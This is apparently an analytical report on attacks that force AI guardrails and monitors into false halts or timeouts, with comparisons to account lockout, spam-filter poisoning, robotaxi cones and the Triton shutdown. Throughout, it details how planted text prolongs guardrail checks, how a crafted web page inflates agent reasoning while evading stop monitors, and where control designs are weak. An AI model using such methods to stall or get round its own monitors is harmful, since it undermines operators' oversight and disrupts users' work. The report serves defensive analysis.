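With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks are too small to mean much, but the individual actions are more informative. When the system blocked actions whose checks timed out, it stopped 34 of 55 actions. When it allowed them, ten checks timed out during an 11-step checkout, and the agent entered payment details and placed the order almost entirely without review. The average delay of 57.5 seconds is longer than the time limit, perhaps because the agent retried actions after a block.

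The limit was already 23 times the length of a normal check. Raising it would let more checks finish but would also let the attacker occupy the guardrail for longer. Lowering it would cut off more harmless checks that need careful reasoning. No limit avoids this tradeoff as long as planted text can make a check exceed it.

A limit controls costs and protects other agents, so Zhou and colleagues understate its value when they conclude that it merely changes how the system fails. In the online shop, the guardrail's token use fell from 31,203 per task to 2,409 when the system allowed actions at the limit. In the queueing example, a 10-second limit would cut the other nine agents' average wait after the first slow check from 53 seconds to about 3, though the agent that read the document would still be stuck or unchecked.

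The operator can also make different choices for different actions. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when a check takes too long, while letting lower-risk ones go ahead with mandatory logging and escalation. In the online shop, this could have stopped the payment but let the agent keep searching for products. The design also includes a circuit breaker that puts the whole deployment into a reduced mode after repeated timeouts. This stops a slow guardrail from causing failures elsewhere, but an attacker who can cause timeouts could trip the breaker deliberately, so that a delay in one agent reduces service for everyone.

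### How exposed commercial coding agents are

Zhou and colleagues did not attack commercial coding agents, because they could not see those products' guardrail output. They suggest that Claude Code's auto mode combines the agent and guardrail in one model, as OpenHands does. But Anthropic describes a separate classifier that doesn't receive tool results, so a poisoned README of the kind that slowed OpenHands would not reach that classifier.

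The classifier's first stage also writes only one token, so it has no reasoning to prolong. The second stage writes only if the first flags an action, so an attacker would have to trigger a flag. The attacker would also need to get the checklist into the classifier's input, perhaps by editing CLAUDE.md or persuading the agent to copy the text into a command. If the attack succeeded, Anthropic would pay for most of the extra tokens, because it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for them in August 2026.

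OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the guardrail in Codex, the company's coding agent, as an agent itself. The guardrail normally receives relevant tool results along with the proposed action, and it can look up missing information, though it rarely does. Text planted in a file could therefore reach the guardrail directly.

However, the reviewer runs far less often than the guardrails in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer checks only actions that need to exceed those limits. In a snapshot that OpenAI calls illustrative, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which denied seven. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would involve about 14 reviews, so an attacker would have far fewer chances to delay the task.

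Codex appears to fail closed when the reviewer times out. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a developer's note on an early version, lists timeouts among the errors that lead to a denial. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is unsafe. This may stop the agent from abandoning a harmless plan. Codex also ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. If timeouts do not count toward these limits, a series of them would not end the turn, and the agent could go on asking and waiting.

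### Slowing an agent without triggering a stop

An attacker may also want to keep the agent running, because a halt would end the waste of time and money that the attack causes. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent take several times as long while still finishing its task correctly. The attacks target the agent itself, and the paper counts a refusal or an early stop as a success for the defender.

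OTora first uses a short piece of planted text to lead the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a difficult problem that seems relevant to the task, and it encourages the agent to keep reasoning at length. Agents of this type reread their whole history before each action, so the page keeps slowing them down after they leave it. The problem slows the agent because the agent treats it as part of its task, whereas puzzles barely slow a guardrail.

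A search program writes many versions of the page and gives each a score of

*I* + *F* − *V*.

*I* is the average increase in reasoning tokens per step after the agent reads the page, *F* measures whether the agent still gets the right result, and *V* is how much the increase varies between runs. Including *F* and *V* raised the share of runs in which the page took effect to 92 per cent, from 52 per cent when the program optimised for *I* alone.

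A shopping agent running on Llama 3.1 70B normally took 30 seconds per task. After reading the page, it took 325 seconds and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, but it still bought the right item about as often as before, in roughly 96 per cent of cases. On GPT-3.5, the time rose from 18 to 170 seconds. Both steps succeeded in about 87 per cent of attempts on the Llama model, whose internal values the attacker could see, and in 48 per cent on GPT-3.5, which the attacker could only query. When the researchers reused the Llama attack unchanged on GPT-3.5, the rate was 21 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones may be less likely to follow instructions on a web page.

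Li, Mu and colleagues argue that automatic stops mostly respond to wrong actions, abandoned goals and broken rules. An agent under this attack shows none of these, so nothing triggers a stop. The researchers also tested a monitor that detects unusual amounts of reasoning and ends a task if any step uses more than μ + *c*σ tokens. Here μ is the average for harmless steps, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) and *c* sets how strict the monitor is. The last column of the table is calculated from the drop in the attack's success rate, which was 87 per cent without the monitor.

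| Limit per step | Harmless tasks stopped | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 3σ | 7% | 8% |
| μ + 2σ | 16% | 20% |
| μ + 1.5σ | 28% | 33% |
| μ + σ | 45% | 56% |

The monitor was only slightly more likely to stop an attack than a harmless task. With 50 tasks in each setting, some of that difference could be due to chance.

This is surprising for an attack that multiplies reasoning by nine or more. Li and colleagues explain that the extra reasoning is spread over many steps, so no single step stands out. But at the limit of μ + 1.5σ, the attacks that got through still averaged 9.2 times the normal number of tokens per step. Unless the researchers calculated the two averages differently, those steps could stay under the limit only if σ was more than five times μ, which means the harmless steps in this test varied enormously in length. This kind of limit should work better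 for an agent whose steps are more uniform.

Another defence discarded web content that seemed irrelevant to the task. At a fairly strict setting, this reduced the attack's success rate from 87 to 48 per cent, but the agent's accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 95 to 64 per cent. The filter had trouble telling attack content from legitimate content because the search had favoured pages that fitted the task.

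A limit on the whole task would be harder to avoid than a limit on each step. If a shopping task normally takes 30 seconds, a two-minute deadline would stop one that would otherwise take 325 seconds. The researchers discuss such budgets but did not test them, and they warn that a fixed budget would also cut off legitimate tasks that need a long time. With a deadline, the operator would no longer pay for five minutes of wasted reasoning, but the attack would instead stop the agent before it finished work it was doing correctly, leaving the user without the purchase.

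## Attacks on automatic stops outside AI monitoring

Login systems, network filters, vehicles and industrial plants also stop automatically when something looks wrong. Some of these stops have been public knowledge for years, so they offer evidence of what people do once they know how to trigger one.

### Locking out the rightful owner

Many login systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing thousands of them. The correct password does not work during the lock, so anyone who knows a user's username can keep that user out by typing wrong passwords. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, rates this attack as highly likely and notes that it takes no programming skill.

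MITRE gives the example of an eBay auction. eBay displayed the user ID of the highest bidder, so in the final minutes a rival could lock that bidder's account by entering three wrong passwords, then place a bid that the victim could not answer. MITRE calls the example famous but does not name an auction where this happened.

A lockout does more damage when one login gives access to many services. In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues studied Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to provide such logins. A multinational company with more than 5,000 employees let them attack a test account. Using only public information, they sent about 200 wrong passwords a minute, or 13 kilobytes of traffic per second. The company had no defence against the attack, and the account stayed locked for as long as it continued.

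The researchers chose that rate to defeat even the most lenient policy they had found. Most recommended policies are stricter, so an attacker would need far fewer attempts. The table's last column is calculated from the other two and excludes the time that the attempts take.

| Recommended policy, as Liu and colleagues report it | Failures before a lock | Length of lock | Attempts per hour to keep an account locked |
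|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute (security training) | 5 | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Payment card industry | 6 | 30 minutes | 12 |
| Microsoft, Windows Server | 10 | 15 minutes | 40 |
| Microsoft, Azure cloud service | 10 | 1 minute | 600 |
| NIST, most lenient settings | 100 | 30 seconds | 12,000 |

A stricter lockout policy protects an account better against password guessing but makes it easier for an attacker to lock. The same tradeoff applies to Claude Code's limit of three blocked actions in a row. A lower limit would stop a compromised agent sooner, but it would also let an attacker pause a harmless one with fewer blocks.

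Liu and colleagues also searched for public login pages at 2,066 organisations. They judged about 77 per cent of the Fortune 1000 companies and 58 per cent of the universities to be vulnerable. They did not try to lock any accounts there, so some of these organisations may have had protections that the search could not detect.

### How login systems adapted

Security guidance now treats lockout itself as a risk. Automatic locks are usually temporary because they can cause denial of service, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, which reproduces part of a US government security standard. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a checklist for web developers, suggests alternatives such as increasing delays between attempts. NIST's current digital identity guidelines still require a system to disable a password after at most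 100 consecutive failed attempts, but they allow extra measures to keep attackers from locking out the rightful user.

Some operators exempt their most important accounts from automatic lockout. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* says that the company's network software never locks certain administrator accounts, and that attackers may then try to guess those passwords. The exemption keeps administrators from losing access during an attack, but it leaves the accounts most valuable to an intruder without that protection.

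Lockouts also create work for the operator. A user of ARIN, the organisation that registers internet addresses in North America, asked it to stop locking accounts after five failed logins. The user described the attack as "fairly trivial" and expected the change to reduce calls to customer service.

Wrong passwords still lock an account that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, because Active Directory asks for that proof only after it receives the right password. Liu and colleagues proposed two ways to mark a user's own login attempts. The user's home router can store a token from an earlier successful login, or the user can add a private code to the username. Attempts with a valid token or code have a separate failure limit, so a stranger's failures do not count toward it. In 20 trials of each version, the rightful user always logged in successfully during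 an attack, with an added delay of 80 to 180 milliseconds.

This works because the owner's attempts arrive separately from the attacker's, and the owner can supply something the attacker does not have. Text planted in a document reaches an AI monitor through the legitimate user's own session, so a separate count for that user would not help. Counting alarms separately for each sender could help an agent that serves many outsiders, such as a customer service assistant. Even then, the monitor would have to decide what deserved an alarm, whereas a login system only has to check whether a password is correct.

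### Network filters that write their own rules

Network filters often recognise a worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes in its traffic. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) generates signatures automatically so that defenders can respond to new worms. It looks for patterns in traffic from machines that have behaved suspiciously.

Chung and Mok (2006) described how an attacker can turn an automatic signature generator such as Autograph against the network it protects, in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues summarise the method in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attacker first makes Autograph mark their machine as suspicious, then uses that machine to send traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph writes a rule against the pattern, and the filter blocks genuine users whose traffic matches it.

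Anyone who can send traffic to the network can try this attack. The damage can continue after the attacker has left, because the rule stays in force until someone removes it.

One precaution is to test each new rule on a sample of normal traffic before using it. In a 2007 follow-up paper, Chung and Mok presented two versions of the attack that get past this test if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they consider common. A sample presumably cannot include everything that legitimate users will send later, so a rule that passes the test may still block legitimate traffic that is rare or new.

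Chung and Mok demonstrated their attack on a research system, so their work does not show what a company would lose or change after a real attack. The comparison with AI monitors is also limited, because a typical guardrail judges each action without writing a permanent rule. But an operator could create the same weakness by automatically adding phrases from flagged content to a blocklist. If the operator shared that list among customers, an attack on one could block harmless work for all the others.

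### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an outsider could make SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, unusable by sending it email. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Suppose that the training mail contains *L* legitimate emails and *S* spam emails, and that a particular word appears in *l* of the legitimate ones and *s* of the spam. The word's basic spam score is

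*Ls* / (*Ls* + *Sl*).

The score is 0 for a word that appears only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word that appears only in spam. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines the most informative scores in a message into a total between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message as spam if the total is above 0.9 and as "unsure" if it is between 0.15 and 0.9.

The attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The victim correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them, so the filter associates thousands of ordinary words with spam. For example, a word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 10 of 5,000 spam emails has a basic spam score of 0.17. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary emails, the score is 0.69. A word found in only five legitimate emails and no spam, such as a colleague's surname, would go from 0 to 0.95 if the attacker's list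 included it.

In the experiment, Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones, so the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training mail. When the attack emails contained a list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate messages. They judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate.

The figure of 1 per cent understates the attack's size, because each email was very long. The researchers acknowledge that 204 of these emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary mail combined. A limit on the size of training messages might have stopped this version of the attack.

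An attacker can also block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words likely to appear in it. The researchers added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the 20 messages they tested. This attack may be harder to notice than a general failure, since the victim might not know that the bid exists.

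The general attack takes up users' time, because they have to search their spam folders for real messages or switch the filter off. Either way, they see more spam, which may be what the attacker wanted. Barreno and colleagues had raised the same possibility for intrusion detectors two years earlier.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that made the results much worse. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it could not identify the emails aimed at a single message, because their effect appeared only when that message arrived. The second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds after training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but the filter then labelled almost all spam as "unsure".

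On the SpamBayes mailing list, one contributor suggested that the first defence might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar intuitively when he trained his filter by hand. The exchange does not show that the project changed its software.

SpamBayes was easy to poison because it trained on mail from strangers, but in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, the attacker had to get examples into a dataset that the developer had chosen. An operator who regularly retrained a guardrail on whatever it had recently flagged would let outsiders poison it in much the same way as SpamBayes. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a misfiled email is still in the spam folder but a halted agent may leave a task half finished.

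### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, in protest against the use of the city as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one car standing still with its lights flashing, and reports that the cars do not move until someone removes the cone. The group had done this dozens of times and encouraged others to join in. Fortune (2023) quotes a video that said "anyone can do it" and told people to choose an empty car.

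Each cone took one car out of service for a short time, and the company had to recover it. According to Mission Local, the activists found that a crew could arrive within ten minutes. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a technician had to reset the car, so removing the cone may not always have been enough. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at a time and Cruise had up to 300, so a few people on bicycles could not stop either fleet. But every stopped car also obstructed road users who had no part in the dispute.

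The companies' visible response was to send crews. Neither company answered questions about why a cone could disable its cars, so it is unclear whether either changed its software. The protest did not achieve its immediate political aim, since California's regulator voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

Stopping may have been the right response to a cone on the bonnet, because a loose object could block a sensor or fall into traffic. If so, a more accurate detector would not have prevented the protest, since the activists had created a good reason for the car to stop. Correct blocks can pause Claude Code in much the same way.

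The comparison between cones and planted documents fails mainly on scale and visibility. An activist has to walk up to each car with a cone, while one planted document can reach many agents. A recovery crew can see the cone immediately, but clawtom and its operator took twelve hours to find the planted refusal string.

### Planners stopped by objects beside the road

A cone on the bonnet can stop a self-driving car, and so can objects that don't touch it. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary objects beside the road could make driving software stop permanently, even when the lane was empty. They studied the planner, the part of the software that decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes. Their attacker could add objects such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles but could not tamper with the car.

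To find these weaknesses, the researchers wrote rules for situations in which a car should keep going, so that they could recognise an unnecessary stop. One rule is that stationary objects entirely outside the lane should not make the car stop following the lane. A program called PlanFuzz then generated objects at random, moved any that broke the rules to the nearest permitted position, and ran the planner.

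Most arrangements did not change the car's decision, so PlanFuzz also measured how close the planner's code had come to deciding to stop. For example, it could compare the free width that the planner calculated with the width of the car. It kept the arrangements that came closest, varied them and tested the new versions.

The researchers tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, starting from 11,912 situations recorded in simulated driving. They found nine weaknesses. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. They checked the results by hand and found no false positives.

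One weakness in Apollo came from a safety margin. The planner added 0.4 metres to the side of every stationary object, including those outside the lane. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, a box at each edge therefore reduced the calculated space to

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres.

Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treated an empty lane with two boxes outside it as blocked. The boxes could be up to five metres apart along the road. For the attack to work with boxes equally far from the lane, each has to be within about 10 centimetres of the lane's edge. If the lane is at least 2.91 metres wide, two boxes outside it would not trigger this error. Autoware used an even larger margin in similar logic, so the exact limits depend on the software.

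The tests used simulation and recorded sensor data, and Wan told KQED that his findings were not specific to Cruise or Waymo. The paper cites a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that were not blocking its path. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but Waymo had not published a cause. The car called remote operators twice, but this made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

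Wan and colleagues point out that stopping can be dangerous, for example on a motorway exit or in front of a fire station. Reducing the margin would make unnecessary stops less likely but might bring the car too close to real obstacles. They attribute the Apollo error to how the planner sets and applies the margin, so a narrower repair might be to treat objects outside the lane differently from those inside it. By publication, they had confirmed the same weakness in Apollo's latest version.

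This method would be harder to apply to AI monitors. Apollo's rules are written in code, so engineers can find the line that causes a stop, and a map shows whether a box is outside the lane. A language model used as a guardrail has no such line, and outside text may be relevant to its verdict. Anthropic comes close to a rule of this kind by withholding tool results from Claude Code's classifier.

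### The Triton shutdown

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, which monitors the process independently and shuts it down when conditions become unsafe. In August 2017, an attacker used malware called Triton against such a system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Dark Reading's *TRITON Attacker Disrupts ICS Operations, While Botching Attempt to Cause Physical Damage* reports that the malware was disguised as a program for reviewing the system's logs.

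An attacker reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to replace the controllers' code. The controllers have redundant processors that compare their code. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the code failed this check, after which some controllers entered a safe state and shut the plant down.

The attacker probably did not intend the shutdown. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, stated with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and stopped the plant by accident. The Washington Times (2017) quotes this assessment, and CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, an entry in a collection of cyber incidents for lawyers, also gives physical damage as the apparent aim. These accounts draw on the same investigation, so they are not independent evidence.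 The outcome supports Mandiant's view, though, because the shutdown led the owner to investigate and find the malware, which an attacker still preparing to cause damage would have had good reason to avoid.

Triton is therefore better evidence for failing closed when someone has tampered with the monitor, and does not count as an induced halt. The plant lost operating time, but Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* cites reports that the victim suffered no harm because the plant shut down safely. If the controllers had kept running with altered code, the plant might have had no working protection when it needed it.

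Triggering this stop required far more access than placing a cone or entering wrong passwords. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the attacker came in through the plant's ordinary control system, which was connected to the safety system. Separating the two would have closed that route. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, sent its customers an advisory, but these accounts don't describe any changes the plant's owner made.

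An AI company could check in a similar way that nobody has altered a guardrail's code or parameters, but the check would not detect text planted in a document, because the text leaves the guardrail unchanged. Two identical copies of the guardrail would probably raise the same false alarm, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. A refinery also has a shutdown procedure designed to leave it in a safe condition, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never begun.

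## How monitors are built to resist induced halts

Some defences make false alarms harder to cause, and others make them less disruptive. Developers could also prevent false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but more harm would then get through. The extra harm a defence lets through therefore matters as much as the number of halts it avoids.

### Keeping outside text away from the monitor

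An attacker who plants text in a web page usually needs the monitor to read it. Claude Code removes tool results from its classifier's input, so neither the Shai-Hulud weapons text nor a planted checklist would reach that classifier directly. In the multi-agent test by Zhou and colleagues, checklists planted in tool results made the guardrail generate 9.7 times as much text as usual on average, compared with 1.6 times for checklists in the user's instructions. This suggests that blocking tool results is more important.

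Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at catching real cases of agents overstepping their instructions when it also received tool results and the agent's own prose. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least harm, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

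Isolation can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. The classifier that watches a subagent treats the delegating agent's instructions as the user's message. A task the user never requested would then look authorised, so Anthropic checks the task when the first agent hands it over. If the first agent copies a passage from a web page into its instructions, the subagent's classifier will read that outside text too. Anthropic reports no test of whether an attacker could cause false alarms this way.

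A monitor that looks for dangerous content can't be isolated from it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the safety classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including memory, search results, files and material from connected services. Text the user did not type can therefore trigger them.

Developers can still label outside text and instruct the monitor to treat it as material to assess, not as a request from the user. This should help against attacks like the Shai-Hulud worm, where a planted request could pass for the user's own. Indirect evidence comes from Li and colleagues' retrieval experiments, in which planted requests for dangerous information rarely made GPT-5.2 refuse, so models can apparently learn to tell such requests from the user's. But the same researchers also caused refusals with readable documents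 that contained no request, and a label would probably do little against those. Labelling could also make a monitor miss more harm if it discounts outside text too heavily, since a malicious user can put a forbidden request in an attached file.

### Judging the action

A monitor can also base its verdict on what an action would do. Anthropic instructs Claude Code's classifier to judge a command by its effect, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script. It also treats joined commands as one action.

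Anthropic wrote these rules to stop agents from disguising harmful commands. They should also reduce false alarms, because an alarming word in a file name does not change what a command does. But Ji and colleagues found many more false positives when a request concerned a high-impact system, so the classifier evidently still responds to an action's context. The rules also do not help when an attacker steers an agent into attempting something forbidden, because the block is then correct.

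Operators can prevent some mistaken blocks by giving the classifier a list of their own domains, storage and code repositories. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, so it may treat an upload to the company's own server as a leak. Each location added to the list becomes more attractive to an attacker, because the classifier may then let the agent send sensitive data there.

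A monitor that judges only an agent's actions misses harm when each action looks innocent. Anthropic suggests adding a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, which could detect a harmful plan behind those actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

### Removing reserved strings

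Frichette recommends removing Anthropic's test string from user input, retrieved documents and tool results before they reach the model. Removing it doesn't cause the monitor to miss any harm, because the string was harmless. This filtering stops only that attack, which Anthropic has since patched.

The filter should delete the string and pass on the rest of the text. If it rejected the whole document, an attacker could still use the string to keep an agent from reading it. A provider could avoid the problem altogether by letting developers trigger a test refusal through a setting in the software's request, which text in a web page cannot change.

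### A second, slower check

In staged confirmation, a fast monitor flags suspicious activity and a slower one decides whether to halt. If the fast monitor flags a share *a* of harmless actions and the slower one upholds a share *b* of those flags, the false positive rate is *ab*. If the fast monitor flags a share *c* of harmful actions and the slower one upholds a share *d* of those flags, the share of harmful actions missed is 1 − *cd*. The slower monitor is useful when *b* is much smaller than *d*.

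The share of flags that the second stage of auto mode upheld can be calculated from Anthropic's results for the two stages. It upheld about 5 per cent of the false flags (0.4 ÷ 8.5), 89 per cent of the correct flags in the real cases of overreach and 96 per cent of those in the artificial data thefts. Losing some correct flags to remove most of the false ones is a good trade-off for most coding work, but less so where a single missed action could be disastrous.

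Anthropic measured these rates on ordinary traffic, and they may not hold during an attack. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same input, so text that triggers the first may also trigger the second. The same text would be less likely to trigger a second check that used different evidence, such as a trial run of the command in a sandbox.

An attacker may also benefit when the second stage correctly clears a harmless call, because the agent has to wait for the result. The first stage normally sends 8.5 per cent of harmless calls to the second. If an attacker could get every harmless call flagged, the second stage would run about 12 times as often on those calls.

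OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar arrangement for users of its models. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can hold back the reply while it runs additional checks. The user receives the reply only if the checks pass. A false alarm that these checks correct therefore only delays the reply.

### Voting among several monitors

An operator can also run several monitors at once and halt the system only if enough of them agree. Suppose there are *n* monitors, each with a chance *a* of raising a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. The chance that a particular group of *i* monitors fires while the others stay silent is *a*ⁱ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The number of possible groups of that size is C(*n*, *i*) = *n*! / (*i*!(*n* − *i*)!). The chance that at least *k* monitors fire is therefore the sum over every group size from *k* to *n*:

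P(at least *k* fire) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*ⁱ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* = *k* to *n*.

For example, take three monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless actions and miss 10 per cent of harmful ones. If a halt requires two votes, the chance of a false halt is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent.

Harm gets through when at least two monitors miss it, which has a chance of

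3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

The table compares this rule with others. In the last column, the attacker can make one monitor fire at will, and the others make their usual errors.

| Monitors that must fire | False halts | Harm missed | False halts if an attacker can fire one monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.1% | 100% |
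| At least two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 1.99% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27.1% | 0.01% |

In every column, requiring two votes out of three is better than using a single monitor. It also limits an attacker who can trigger one monitor, because a halt then needs a false alarm from at least one of the other two, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent.

Industrial safety systems often use the same rule, which engineers call two-out-of-three voting. The plant shuts down when at least two of three sensors report danger, so one broken sensor can neither stop production nor prevent a necessary shutdown. This protection depends on the sensors failing independently, so engineers try to avoid shared causes of failure, for example by using different types of sensor or separate power supplies.

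The monitors' errors are harder to keep independent against an attacker, who can choose one input that affects every monitor. If a payload triggers false alarms in all three, the system halts under any voting rule. If each planted document has a 5 per cent chance of doing this, the false halt rate is at least 5 per cent, far above the 0.03 per cent calculated for independent errors.

Measuring how well attacks transfer between models gives a rough idea of when voting would work. Shi and colleagues altered pictures to trigger Llama Guard 3 Vision and succeeded in 82.8 per cent of attempts. The same pictures triggered LLaVA-Guard 0.9 per cent of the time and Qwen-Guard 3.7 per cent. If these results were independent, requiring two of the three models to flag a picture would reduce the attack's success rate to about 4 per cent.

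The result is very different for three generations of Llama Guard. Text that Zhang and colleagues optimised on the third generation triggered that model 98.8 per cent of the time, the second generation 65.8 per cent and the first 27.8 per cent. If the votes are again assumed to be independent, the attacker would still win at least two of the three about 75 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of their pictures to differences in how the guard models represent images; the Llama Guard models have much more in common with one another.

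Both estimates assume that the attacker optimised against only one monitor. An attacker who knew about all the monitors could search for an input that triggered at least two of them, and neither study tested this.

Using models from different companies may not be enough either, since Zhou and colleagues' planted checklists worked across several model families. They also point out that ShieldAgent, the desktop guardrail that makes three checks per action, gives each check the full text of what the agent has observed, so one planted passage reaches all three.

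Giving the monitors different evidence should work better. One could read the content, another only the proposed action, and a third the network traffic. But requiring two votes would then miss more of the harm that only one monitor can detect. If only the content monitor can detect instructions for making a weapon, for example, nearly all of them would get through. An operator could require two votes for dangers that several monitors can detect and one vote for the rest, but an attacker would then try to cause a false alarm about a danger that needs only one vote.

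Voting can also help when one monitor is slow. Two matching verdicts settle a two-out-of-three vote, so the system does not have to wait for the third. This requires enough computing power to run three monitors on every action.

### Limits on time and tokens

When a guardrail reaches its time limit without a verdict, the operator still has to decide what to do. One way to make this happen less often is to have a fast classifier decide instead. The classifier would make more mistakes, as auto mode's first stage does on its own, but an attacker cannot prolong a one-token answer.

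Operators can also give each agent its own allowance of guardrail time. An agent that reads a planted checklist would then use up its allowance and wait, while the guardrail kept checking other agents' actions. This would prevent most of the delays in the earlier example of ten agents sharing a guardrail, without reducing the number of actions it checks.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training guardrails to be less likely to follow templates in the material they review, but did not test this. Such training might also make a guardrail worse at following its genuine template, so a test would have to measure accuracy as well as answer length.

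### Per-user identifiers and the scope of a halt

A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models may have thousands of users, and all their requests reach OpenAI through the company's account. If one user keeps sending forbidden requests, OpenAI may suspend the whole account.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation can lose access when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. The organisation can reduce this risk by sending each request with a safety identifier, a stable code for the user who made it. OpenAI may then suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. The guide refers to a seven-day period, and organisations can appeal if they need access back sooner. It also notes that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

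The *Safety checks* guide describes a slower process for GPT-5 and later models, currently focused mainly on biology and chemistry. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access. The warning gives the organisation time to find the user responsible, which is easier if it already labels requests by user.

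The identifier does not have to reveal who the user is. OpenAI suggests hashing the username or email address, and using a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes these identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Safety identifiers are optional. Developers have to send them separately through each of OpenAI's programming interfaces, so a company could protect its text chatbot and forget its voice assistant.

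Identifiers work well against a hostile user with one account, but less well against someone with a hundred. OpenAI warns that an organisation can still lose all its access after repeated violations, and it tells customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. A service that lets anyone sign up for free is therefore still exposed to an attacker who wants to get it suspended.

Using identifiers also means treating the user who sends a flagged request as responsible for its content. If an employee's agent reads a planted document that triggers the classifier, the flag goes on the employee's identifier. For high-confidence violations, the *Safety checks* guide says that OpenAI blocks the identifier completely and cannot currently unblock it. The identifier protects the employee's colleagues, but the employee could lose access permanently. Giving the employee a new identifier would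 restore access, but customers are supposed to stop blocked users from returning that way.

When an attack comes through a document, it makes more sense to isolate the document than to halt the sessions that open it. If 20 sessions halt shortly after opening the same file, the operator can withhold the file and let the sessions continue. An attacker who can edit an important file could still make it unavailable, but the agents could do any work that does not depend on it.

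OpenAI publishes no figures in these guides on how many organisations it suspends or how many suspensions are mistaken. The case for identifiers therefore rests on the system's design, without measurements of how well it works under attack.

### Falling back to another model

A fallback lets work continue after a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can have a second Claude model answer when a safety classifier stops the first. They can use the model Anthropic recommends for that type of refusal or choose up to three models themselves. Claude's own apps switch models by default, but developers using the API have to turn fallback on.

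Allowing a second model to answer a flagged request could let some harm through. Anthropic chooses this fallback model according to each model's capabilities, and the fallback has its own safeguards. Anthropic offers no fallback for requests that seem designed to extract a model's internal reasoning, so an attacker who wanted to stop Claude completely would do better to trigger the classifier for those requests than the one for cybersecurity.

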